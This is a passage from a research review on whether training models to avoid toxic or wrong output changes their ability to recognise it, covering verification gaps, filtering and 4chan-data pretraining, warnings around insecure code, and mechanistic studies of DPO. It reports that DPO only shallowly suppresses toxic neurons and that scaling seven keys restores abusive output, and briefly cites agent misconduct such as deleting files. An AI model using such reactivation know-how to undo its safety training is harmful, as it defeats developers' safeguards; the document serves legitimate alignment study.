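OpenAI later trained critics directly, using human feedback to teach them to point out problems in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred their critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases.

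Judging looks much less reliable in models without this kind of training. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much a model's accuracy changes when it keeps only the answers it rates highly. On school mathematics problems, accuracy changed by a few percentage points across seven sizes of Qwen-1.5, a family of open models, and sometimes fell. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 points with one way of filtering its answers and gained 1.8 with another. Because the result depended on the filtering method, neither figure is strong evidence of how well the model judges in general.

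### Models that write better than they understand

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) seems to contradict the finding that models judge better than they produce. It proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. The hypothesis is that if a person and a model perform equally well at producing work on a task, the person will do substantially better on tests of understanding.

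The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, summaries, common sense and similar tasks. Crowd workers judged whether the written answers were correct. In a separate test, models and people had to pick the correct answer from several candidates. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than them at picking the correct one. Both models did so on 7.

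GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong ones were about something else. When the wrong summaries had subtle errors, its accuracy fell to 19 per cent, while people remained accurate. The drop was much smaller on a dialogue task, and the researchers found that models struggled most with long answers. The infestation post is similarly subtle, so a test made up of slurs and recipes would not show whether a model could recognise it.

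The researchers also had models write a text and then answer questions about it. GPT-4 could write a news article to fit a given summary, for instance, but often made mistakes when it had to pick out the summary that fitted its article. People who read the same article did better. The researchers assumed that people would do better still on articles they had written themselves, but did not test this.

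The paradox is compatible with the findings of Saunders and colleagues, because it compares a model with people, while they compared a model's judgement with its own production. A model can judge well enough to improve its own answers and still judge worse than a person who writes equally well. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the 19 per cent figure is weak evidence about current models. The warning against inferring good judgement from good writing, as one might with a person, has lasted better.

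### Facts that a model can confirm but not state

Most models have seen an unknown amount of text about any given fact, so it is hard to tell why they can judge a statement about it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten wordings and used these to train eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

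After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to name the cure (generation) and to say whether a proposed cure was correct (verification). The training text only stated the facts and included neither kind of question. Some models tend to answer yes to whatever they are asked, so the researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. For part of the training, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was close to zero. With more training the gap usually closed, although it persisted throughout training in the smallest Phi model. The training loss fell smoothly and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

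Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost much of their ability to state the invented facts. Their accuracy at verifying those facts fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. So a model that no longer produces something may still recognise it, even when nobody has tried to preserve that recognition.

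They looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using real facts from 2002 to 2024 that receive different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. They created false statements by slightly altering the true figures. Averaged over the three topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stated 45 per cent of the facts correctly and correctly judged 73 per cent of statements as true or false. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65 and 83 per cent.

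These averages don't show that either model recognises facts it can't state, because a guessed verdict is right half the time, while a guessed share price is almost never right. A model that knows 45 per cent of the facts and guesses its verdicts on the rest will be right on 45 + 27.5 = 72.5 per cent of statements, almost exactly GPT-5.4's score. The same calculation for Gemini gives 82.5 per cent.

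The evidence is better for facts with moderate coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50 per cent of the time. It accepted 80 per cent of true scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones, an average of 84 per cent. Knowing half the scores and guessing on the rest would give an average of 75 per cent. A rough memory of the game could explain the difference, since it might be enough to rule out a score that is ten points off but not to produce the right one.

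*Mind the Gap* found no gap on a standard set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts appeared often enough in the models' training data to close the gap. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it on the same questions. The two studies also use different wrong answers. In *Mind the Gap*, a model judges its own, which are probably the ones it is most likely to accept as correct.

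### When a model stops giving an answer

One experiment by Davidson and colleagues comes close to avoidance training. After a model had learned an invented fact, they replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The model switched to the new answer and almost entirely stopped giving the old one. But when they asked whether the old answer was correct, it still answered yes, as it did for the new one.

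The training had changed what the model produced without teaching it that the old answer was now wrong, unsurprisingly, since the data never included that statement. Refusal data may also leave out the bad response, whereas preference data can include it, so the experiment is better evidence about imitation than about DPO. It also tested isolated facts, and a model might generalise from examples of hate in a way it can't from one made-up drug.

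Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking about weekly music charts, where the song at a given rank keeps changing. The models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than one that had held the rank a week earlier or later. This could be a leftover from outdated answers, but vagueness about dates would produce the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash made these mistakes about equally often with songs from earlier and later weeks, which suggests vagueness. GPT-5.4 made them more often with songs from earlier weeks, which fits leftovers better.

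The refusals in this study also show that avoiding an error doesn't require recognising it. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, refused most requests for facts with little coverage, such as old lottery numbers. Davidson and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained it to do so, and they consider this desirable because its answers were almost never right. Yet no model refused to judge a statement, and Nano rejected only 29 per cent of the false ones across the three topics. Nano could avoid giving wrong lottery numbers by refusing that type of question, but this didn't enable it to spot wrong numbers in somebody else's text.

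### Why gaps say little about avoidance training

A gap between two of a model's abilities doesn't show where either ability came from. If an aligned model judges work better than it produces it, its base model may have done so too. Saunders and colleagues trained all their models to judge, and Davidson and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions. Neither study varied avoidance training by itself.

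The faults in these studies are also mostly errors. A model gets a sum or a basketball score wrong because it can't do better, so it may well recognise some errors that it can't avoid. But any chat model can avoid hateful text by writing something harmless instead. The forum operator therefore can't infer from evidence about factual errors whether a model is better at recognising hateful text or at avoiding it.

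The best-of-two measurement wouldn't help the operator either. If the model has learned to avoid hate completely, and the researchers score each text only on whether it is hateful, both texts in every pair will get the same score. The win rate will be 50 per cent and the gap zero, however well or badly the model judges hate. To test its judgement, researchers have to give it hateful texts from another source.

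## Experiments that change the training and then test recognition

To find out how avoidance training affects recognition, researchers have to train copies of one model in different ways and give them all the same recognition test. These experiments are the most direct evidence on the question because they can show what a particular kind of training caused, which gaps between a model's abilities can't. The experiments described here varied the training task, the pretraining text, or the warnings around bad examples in the training data.

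### Practising solutions or verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared practice at solving mathematics problems with practice at judging solutions. (They are a different group from the one that measured ranking accuracy.) They started with three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another only to judge solutions, each for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

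In solve training, the model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The algorithm, called group relative policy optimisation, then works out how each solution did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward for solution $j$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and two of the eight are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

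This trains the model to avoid wrong answers. Its conditions favour the idea that avoidance teaches recognition, because the model writes both bad and better responses and receives different scores for them.

In judge training, the model also solves problems, but only to produce solutions for it to judge. The researchers show it a problem with one of its own solutions and ask whether the solution is correct. It earns a reward for matching the program's verdict, not for solving the problem. Chen and colleagues dropped problems on which every solution was wrong and kept the numbers of right and wrong solutions equal. Without this balance, a model that had become good at the problems could have earned most of the reward by approving every solution.

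Chen and colleagues then tested all the versions on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model size | Before either training | After solve training | After judge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Solve training barely changed the smallest model's judgement, worsened the middle model's and improved the largest model's. The paper's main claim is that when a model gets better at solving, it doesn't get correspondingly better at checking its own work. The two smaller models fit this claim, but the largest doesn't fit it well, since solve training improved its verdicts nearly as much as judge training did. The advantage of judge training over solve training shrank from 16.4 percentage points in the smallest model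 to 10.5 in the middle one and 0.7 in the largest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but anyone applying the claim to larger models would have to explain why it already fits poorly at 7 billion parameters.

The accuracies are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the solutions were right. If 70 per cent were right, a judge that approved everything would score 70 per cent, more than any model in the table. Judge training may therefore have improved accuracy partly by changing how readily the model approves solutions, rather than by making it better at spotting mistakes. Asking each model to rank solutions would have distinguished between the two explanations.

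### Judging their own solutions

The table shows how well the models judge somebody else's work, but the main claim is about how well they judge their own. To test this, Chen and colleagues tracked the 1.5-billion-parameter model during training and found that it did not get better at judging its own solutions as it learned to solve more problems.

The researchers also tested whether the model's verdicts could improve its final answers. The model wrote many solutions to each problem and judged each one. The researchers then chose the final answer by majority vote, either alone or combined with the verdicts. After solve training, adding the verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2 to 53.0 per cent on one set of problems and from 15.8 to 13.6 per cent on another. It raised accuracy by 0.2 points on a third set and made no difference on the fourth, where the model got nothing right with either method.

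The original model's verdicts hadn't helped much either. They lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points on one set and changed it by 0.2 points or less on the others. The model was therefore a poor judge of its own work both before and after solve training, so the training did not cause this weakness. After judge training, the verdicts raised accuracy modestly on three of the four sets. The largest increase, from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent, was one more correct answer in a competition with 30 problems.

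In another test, the researchers collected a model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps, and asked the models to continue from there without asking for a verdict. A model can only reach the right answer if it notices the mistake or happens to work around it. The judge-trained model did much better than the original, while the solve-trained model did only slightly better. This suggests that solve training had taught the model little about noticing mistakes, either when judging a solution or when working on one. Poor verdicts alone couldn't show this, since a model that notices mistakes while working might still answer "Is this solution correct?" badly because solve training never includes that question.

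### Why judging practice also improved solving

Judge training prepared models to solve problems about as well as solve training did. Averaged over six sets of problems, the judge-trained models solved 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4 per cent, from the smallest model to the largest, and the solve-trained models solved 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9 per cent. The judge-trained models also wrote much shorter solutions, using about a quarter as many tokens at 7 billion parameters.

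These averages compare two kinds of training, so they don't show how much either one improved on the original model. Chen and colleagues give some figures for the original model, but only at the smallest size and using majority votes. At that size, judge training raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.4 points on three sets of problems and left it unchanged on the fourth. At the largest size, the two kinds of training had similar averages, but their results differed by problem set. Solve training was clearly better on two sets of competition problems (65.3 against 59.7 per cent on one, and 18.1 against 11.7 on the other), and judge training was better on three of the remaining four.

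Chen and colleagues think that a model trained to judge becomes better at noticing mistakes in its own reasoning, so it corrects them and makes fewer pointless checks. The test with inserted mistakes supports this. Another, simpler reason may be that learning to give correct verdicts also gives the model practice at solving problems, since one way to check a solution is to solve the problem and compare the answers.

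If the simpler reason is the main one, the result might not extend to hateful text. A model can judge whether the infestation post is hateful without writing a better one. It may learn something about what hate is, but it gets no practice at leaving hate out of its own writing.

The researchers also tried training both skills in one model. When they alternated between periods of solving and judging, the models solved 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 per cent of problems, more than after solve training alone at every size. Mixing both tasks into every training step worked less well, and at the largest size it gave a lower average than solve training. These results, like those of Zhou and colleagues, suggest that a developer who wants a model to both avoid mistakes and find them should train it on both tasks.

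### Removing toxic text before training

Solve training shows the model its wrong answers, whereas filtering the pretraining data keeps it from seeing the bad material. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured how filtering affects recognition. The study is old for this field, but its design suits the question unusually well. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch and changed one aspect of the data at a time.

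For the toxicity filters, the researchers scored every document with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums. It scores how likely a text is to be toxic, from 0 to 1. Toxicity here covers profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. The researchers tried different thresholds, removing the documents that scored above each one. They also trained a model on data with the *least* toxic documents removed.

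To measure toxic output, the researchers had each model continue the beginnings of texts and scored the continuations with the same classifier. To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples from a dataset of offensive or hateful text and tested it on new examples from the same dataset. They scored recognition by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. This score doesn't depend on how readily the model labels texts as toxic.

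The table shows the results for C4, a large collection of web pages. The changes are percentages relative to the model trained on all of C4, averaged over several tests.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in recognition | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
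| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Each stricter filter made the models worse at recognising toxic text, and nearly every one also made them write less of it. With a threshold of 0.5, the model's toxic output fell by about a third, but its recognition fell by less than 2 per cent. Only the strictest filter seriously harmed recognition.

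The harm also varied between datasets. On ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle and implicit toxicity towards minorities, the strictest filter lowered the score from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of DynaHate, whose examples are designed to be difficult for classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. DynaHate includes dehumanising language, the category the infestation post belongs to. A forum operator who used a heavily filtered model might get good results on most posts but poor results on the kind that a list of slurs would miss.

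### Whether less data explains the loss

A strict filter also leaves the model with less text to learn from, which alone might make it worse at everything. Longpre and colleagues provide a good check on this because they also filtered for quality, keeping documents that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest quality filter removed 54 per cent of C4, more than any of the toxicity filters, yet recognition of toxic text rose by 1.8 per cent. It also rose under two of the three milder quality filters. One caption in the paper describes this change as a decrease, but the figures in the table and the main text both show an increase.

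The amount of data therefore can't be the whole explanation. An experiment on the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, supports this. Removing the books, about 7 per cent of the data, lowered recognition by 1.3 per cent, while removing the code and mathematics, about 19 per cent, raised it by 0.2 per cent. Books contain more profane and toxic language than the Pile's other sources, so the drop seems to come from losing toxic text rather than from having less data.

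The quality filters also increased toxic output, by between 7 and 11 per cent. Recognition and production rose together here, and they also moved together in the toxicity results, but they don't always. Removing the highest-quality documents instead increased toxic output by about 10 per cent and made the model slightly worse at recognising toxic text.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The paper gives two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, and on one dataset they differ by 1.9 points (91.2 and 93.1). So a change of 1 per cent at a single threshold means little. The overall decline is more convincing because it continues across five thresholds and the same filters produced a weaker decline on the Pile, reaching 2.7 per cent at the strictest threshold.

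The test may also understate the loss. The researchers trained each model on labelled examples before measuring its recognition, so the scores show only the deficits that this extra training failed to repair. An operator who just asks a filtered model whether a post is hateful doesn't give it that training. Longpre and colleagues suspect that prompted models would show much the same pattern, but they didn't test any.

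### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers should keep toxic text in the pretraining data to help models recognise it, and reduce toxic output later by other means. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested this two years later. The researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the data. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so any change in the model had to come from the added posts. They trained each version twice with different random starting points.

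They had a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles. The researchers define the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another feature. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, the average can't fall below 0.43, and in practice it came out at around 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data had a higher entanglement than the others. As the researchers added more examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the average.

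If this holds for the forum, a model trained on very little hate might represent hatefulness in nearly the same direction as something harmless, such as talk about pests. It would then have trouble distinguishing the infestation post from the rat complaint, and a developer who suppressed the direction for hate would also suppress harmless talk about rats.

The language models behaved roughly as the theory predicts. The researchers asked the pretrained models whether texts from ToxiGen were toxic, using the prompt with four worked examples described earlier, and detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts grew. To test whether the models also encoded toxicity better internally, they trained a probe on each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the one with none,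 but only by about one percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The increase in the number of heads with unusually accurate probes was more noticeable.

That is a small gain for a very large amount of 4chan data, which suggests that the model trained on C4 alone already encoded most of what a probe could find. Longpre and colleagues' results show that C4 itself contains toxic text. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on an equal amount of harmless forum chat, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with how people write on forums rather than from training on abuse.

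### How the added text affected avoidance

The benefit to avoidance was much larger. The researchers steered the models away from toxicity at 30 attention heads, with weak, medium or strong intervention. They then scored the toxicity of the text the models produced from ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means the steering did more damage to the model's general ability.

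| | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no 4chan data | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| Toxicity, 10 per cent 4chan data | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Loss, no 4chan data | 2.60 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 2.88 |
| Loss, 10 per cent 4chan data | 2.62 | 2.65 | 2.85 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model. With steering, it was far less toxic. Strong steering overstates this advantage, because it also did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability. But with weak steering, the 4chan model was still less toxic than the other model with strong steering, and the damage was much smaller. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the 4chan model with weak steering was about as toxic as the other model with medium steering and had a slightly lower loss.

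The steered models were least toxic when 4chan posts made up 10 per cent of the training data, and toxicity rose again beyond that. The researchers warn that the best proportion for other models would have to be found by experiment.

The advantage appeared with ordinary training methods as well as with steering, although its size depended heavily on the method. After DPO, the model trained without 4chan data scored 38.9 for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, and the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan data scored 27.5. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller, 39.3 against 37.6.

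*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* thus supports the reverse effect. Reading toxic text made the models better at recognising it, which may be why they became easier to train out of writing it. The experiment doesn't show that learning to avoid toxic text improves recognition, because the researchers tested detection only before the steering, the fine-tuning and the DPO. A steered model that almost never writes abuse might detect it as well as before, or much worse if steering removes the direction that the model uses to recognise toxicity.

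### Training on bad examples with warnings

If reading bad text helps a model recognise it, a developer might hope to teach both recognition and avoidance by training the model on bad text labelled as bad. A programming textbook does this when it prints insecure code under the words "do not use". Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether training on such warnings teaches a model to avoid the code. The paper is a single-author preprint and its models have at most 3 billion parameters, so its results need more caution than those of the other studies.

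Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, on several versions of the same material, mixed with clean code. One version presented code with security flaws as if it were correct. Another put explicit warnings around the code. A third described the flaws in prose without showing any code, and a fourth only alluded to them, for example in fiction about hackers. He then asked the models to write new programs where such flaws could easily occur, such as ones that query a database or log a user in.

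| Training material | Outputs with the flaws |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions without code | 33.3% |
| Indirect references | 23.3% |
| Only secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings did little or nothing to stop the model from learning to write the flawed code. Even after training on descriptions without code, the model produced twice as many flawed outputs as before. This is probably because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its data. In that data, flawed code follows the words "do not use", so the model learns to write it, and nothing penalises the code itself.

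Enkhbayar calls the rates with and without warnings statistically indistinguishable, but the samples were probably small. All six percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition, or a small multiple of that. With 30 outputs, the uncertainty on the difference would be about 20 percentage points either way, so the warnings could have prevented more than a quarter of the flawed outputs without the test detecting it. The difference from the untrained model is far too large to be due to chance, so the conclusion that warnings offer no reliable protection still stands.

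Recognition is harder to assess, because the experiment measured only what the models wrote, not how well they could judge code. Every output of the model trained with warnings contained a warning, including the 23 per cent that didn't have the flaws. If the model had been using the warning to mark bad code, it should have left it off these outputs, so it had apparently learned the warning as part of the format. An operator who saw a few flawed programs with "do not use" written above them could easily think the model had recognised the flaws.

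Enkhbayar also looked inside a second model, Gemma-2-2B, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. One feature was strongly active when the model wrote flawed code, with or without a warning, and only weakly active when it wrote secure code. He concludes that the model fails to separate describing a flaw from committing it. But a feature that responds to flawed code under any label, and much less to secure code, is also what we would expect if it encoded the flaw itself. It doesn't encode the author's disapproval, so the model may be able to recognise flawed code well without tending to avoid it.

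A result from the prompting tests fits this reading. Telling the model to write secure code didn't help, and neither did asking it to act as a security expert. But when a prompt told it that its training might be compromised, the rate of flawed code fell to zero. The model must therefore have been able to write secure code, or at least to avoid the flaws when a prompt changed its behaviour. The prompting tests are hard to compare with the main experiment, though. For one of the other prompts, the preprint gives a starting rate of 7 per cent, far below the 76.7 per cent in the table, so the fall to zero may be smaller than it looks.

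Labels can reduce bad behaviour when developers use them differently. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* includes a comparison with an older method, which puts a sentence before each pretraining document stating whether it is toxic, then starts each prompt with the non-toxic sentence when the model is in use. This lowered toxicity on ToxiGen prompts from 41.4 to 19.0 but made almost no difference on the second set of prompts. The model in this method also learns only which text follows which label. However, it has seen both labels, each followed by suitable text, and the developer supplies the harmless one. Enkhbayar's models received a request with no label and produced the warning and the flawed code together.

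### From sums and small models to misconduct

None of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are many times bigger. Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for larger models or outside mathematics. They cite earlier work in which larger models and better problem solvers weren't automatically better at checking their own answers, but their own 7-billion-parameter model improved at both solving and checking. At most, their results suggest that developers of large models should test whether training a model to solve problems has also made it good at checking, rather than assume it has.

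Applying these results about wrong sums to hateful posts is a separate problem. Training the two smaller models to solve mathematics problems brought no real improvement in how well they judged another model's work, even though both tasks require mathematics. Giving a stock refusal has much less in common with judging a post, so there is even less reason to expect refusal training to help a model recognise hateful posts.

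A refusing model may still recognise hate well. The smallest Qwen model judged solutions poorly from the start, probably because the mathematics was too hard for it, whereas a model may already be good at recognising hate after pretraining. The results on mathematics are much better evidence of what the training adds than of how well an aligned model will recognise hate in the end.

For the filtering experiments, the amount of text matters as well as the size of the model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the mixture with 10 per cent 4chan data contained about 2 billion tokens of posts. If a large model is trained on 10 trillion tokens, and one token in a thousand still comes from a toxic document after filtering, its training data will include 10 billion tokens of toxic text, several times as many as the small model's. If recognition depends on the amount of toxic text in the training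 data, even careful filtering may do it little harm. If it depends on the proportion, as the toy network might suggest, the loss could persist at any size. The experiments varied the amount and the proportion together, so they can't show which one recognition depends on.

Misconduct by AI agents is further still from what these studies measured. Perspective API can score a comment for toxicity without knowing much about who wrote it or why, and a program can check a sum, but whether an agent was wrong to delete a file depends on what its user asked for. A filter that scores documents one at a time would therefore not reliably remove examples of misconduct from the pretraining data, and a simple program could not reward a model for avoiding it. Flawed code is the closest of the behaviours studied here, and the only evidence on it concerns what a small model writes.

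## What preference training changes inside a model: the case of toxic text

A model that no longer writes abuse after preference training may have lost the ability to write it, or may have kept that ability intact without using it. If the ability is lost, the model could easily have become worse at recognising abuse too. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million parameters, before and after DPO to find out which happens.

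### Where GPT-2 stores toxic words

As GPT-2 processes a token, it keeps a running vector of 1,024 numbers, called the *residual stream*, and each of its 24 layers adds something to it. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which has 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has a *key vector*, which determines when it responds, and a *value vector*, which determines what it adds. Leaving out some constants, the feed-forward part adds

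$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value vectors of neuron $i$, and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. The function $g$ hardly changes large positive numbers and turns negative ones into small negative values close to zero. A neuron therefore responds strongly when the residual stream points in roughly the same direction as its key.

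Adding a value vector to the residual stream makes some next words more likely and others less likely. Researchers can find which words a value vector promotes by comparing it with the vector for each word in the vocabulary.

To find the value vectors that promote abuse, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe used the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. That accuracy isn't conclusive on its own, because it depends on how many of the comments were harmless. But the probe also gave the researchers a direction for toxicity that they could test by steering.

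They then looked for the value vectors closest to this direction by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Many of the closest vectors promoted recognisable kinds of abuse. One in layer 19 promoted swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", one in layer 12 promoted "delusional" and "arrogant", and one in layer 13 promoted "losers", "filthy" and "apes".

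Subtracting these vectors from the last layer made the model less toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extreme abuse, the average toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when the researchers subtracted the layer 19 vector, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's direction.

### What DPO changed

For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation in each pair unguided, and wrote the other while the probe guided it towards abusive text. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208 with little damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Before training, GPT-2 continued "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. Afterwards it wrote "work" and went on to praise the person's work, although the swear word was still its third most likely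 next word.

Yet the weights had hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. However, the toxic neurons' average activations on the same prompts were lower than before.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before DPO the dot product of the residual stream with a toxic neuron's key is 2, so the neuron responds strongly and adds its swear words. DPO leaves the neuron's key and value unchanged but slightly changes many value vectors in earlier layers. Together, these changes shift the residual stream enough to reduce the dot product to 0.2, and the neuron almost stops responding. Nearly 78,000 value vectors come before layer 19, so an average contribution of about −0.00002 to the dot product from each would be enough.

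| | Dot product with the toxic key | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| After DPO | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| After DPO, with the key multiplied by 10 | 2.0 | 1.95 |

Lee and colleagues found an offset of this kind when they compared the residual streams of the two models on the same prompts. The activations had moved in a consistent direction, out of the regions where the toxic neurons respond. Most of the value vectors in the layers just before had changed in the opposite direction, but these changes still contributed to the offset because most neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations at any given moment. If a neuron's activation is −0.1, a change to its value vector reaches the residual stream multiplied by −0.1, which reverses its direction.

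Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and widespread because DPO penalises the model for drifting from its frozen reference copy. Many tiny changes can prevent abusive text on these prompts while leaving most other text unchanged.

If the model still had the mechanism for producing toxic text, it should have been possible to reactivate it. The researchers multiplied the key vectors of only seven toxic neurons by ten (last row of the table), and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it was before DPO. The model's predictions of ordinary text got no worse.

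This is strong evidence that the trained model could still produce abuse, but weaker evidence that the offset explains why it had stopped. Lee and colleagues describe the scaling as enlarging the regions where the toxic neurons respond. But in the simplified formula above, multiplying a key by ten never makes a negative dot product positive, so it only strengthens the response to text that still triggers the neuron a little. Because GPT-2 also adds a constant to each dot product, the scaling could activate a neuron on some borderline text. Amplifying seven toxic neurons tenfold might well make a model abusive regardless of how DPO had worked.

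The published version of the paper adds a larger model, Llama 2 7B. Lee and colleagues again found that DPO had barely changed the weights, and they could again restore the toxicity, but DPO had reduced it through a different mechanism. In Llama 2, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and DPO closed the gates on toxic value vectors.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

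Toxic neurons are less active after DPO, but that doesn't show how much of the drop in toxicity they caused. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. (The group includes Lee but is not the one that argued that DPO can get stuck.) They trained each model with DPO on the pairs from the earlier study. Then they set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations in the trained one, a technique called activation patching. If those neurons were responsible for the drop in toxicity, patching them should have reduced the original model's toxicity about as much as DPO did.

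The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on the same 1,199 prompts. The scores come from a different classifier, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four groups of neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
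| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity direction reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5 per cent in Mistral and about 3 per cent or less in the other two models. Patching only those that clearly promoted toxic words reproduced even less. Toxic neurons do exist, but reducing their activity explains only a small part of DPO's effect.

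To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much DPO had changed each neuron's contribution along the toxicity direction. In every model, between 52 and 58 per cent of the neurons pushed the text less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. The overall reduction in toxicity was the small difference between these two large effects.

They divided the helpful neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. A neuron that points towards toxicity helps when its activation falls, and one that points away helps when its activation rises. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group contained about a quarter of the helpful neurons. In GPT-2, where most activations are negative, 90 per cent of the helpful neurons were in the two groups with negative activations. The earlier explanation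 covered only neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations, which made up 7 per cent of the helpful neurons in GPT-2.

Patching all four groups brought toxicity close to the level after DPO, or below it. This result is less impressive because the researchers selected only neurons that DPO had changed in the direction that lowers toxicity, and left out the harmful changes. That selection also guaranteed that each group's activations moved the right way. It is more informative that all four groups contributed when patched one after another, since this shows that the effect doesn't come only from suppressing neurons that promote toxic text.

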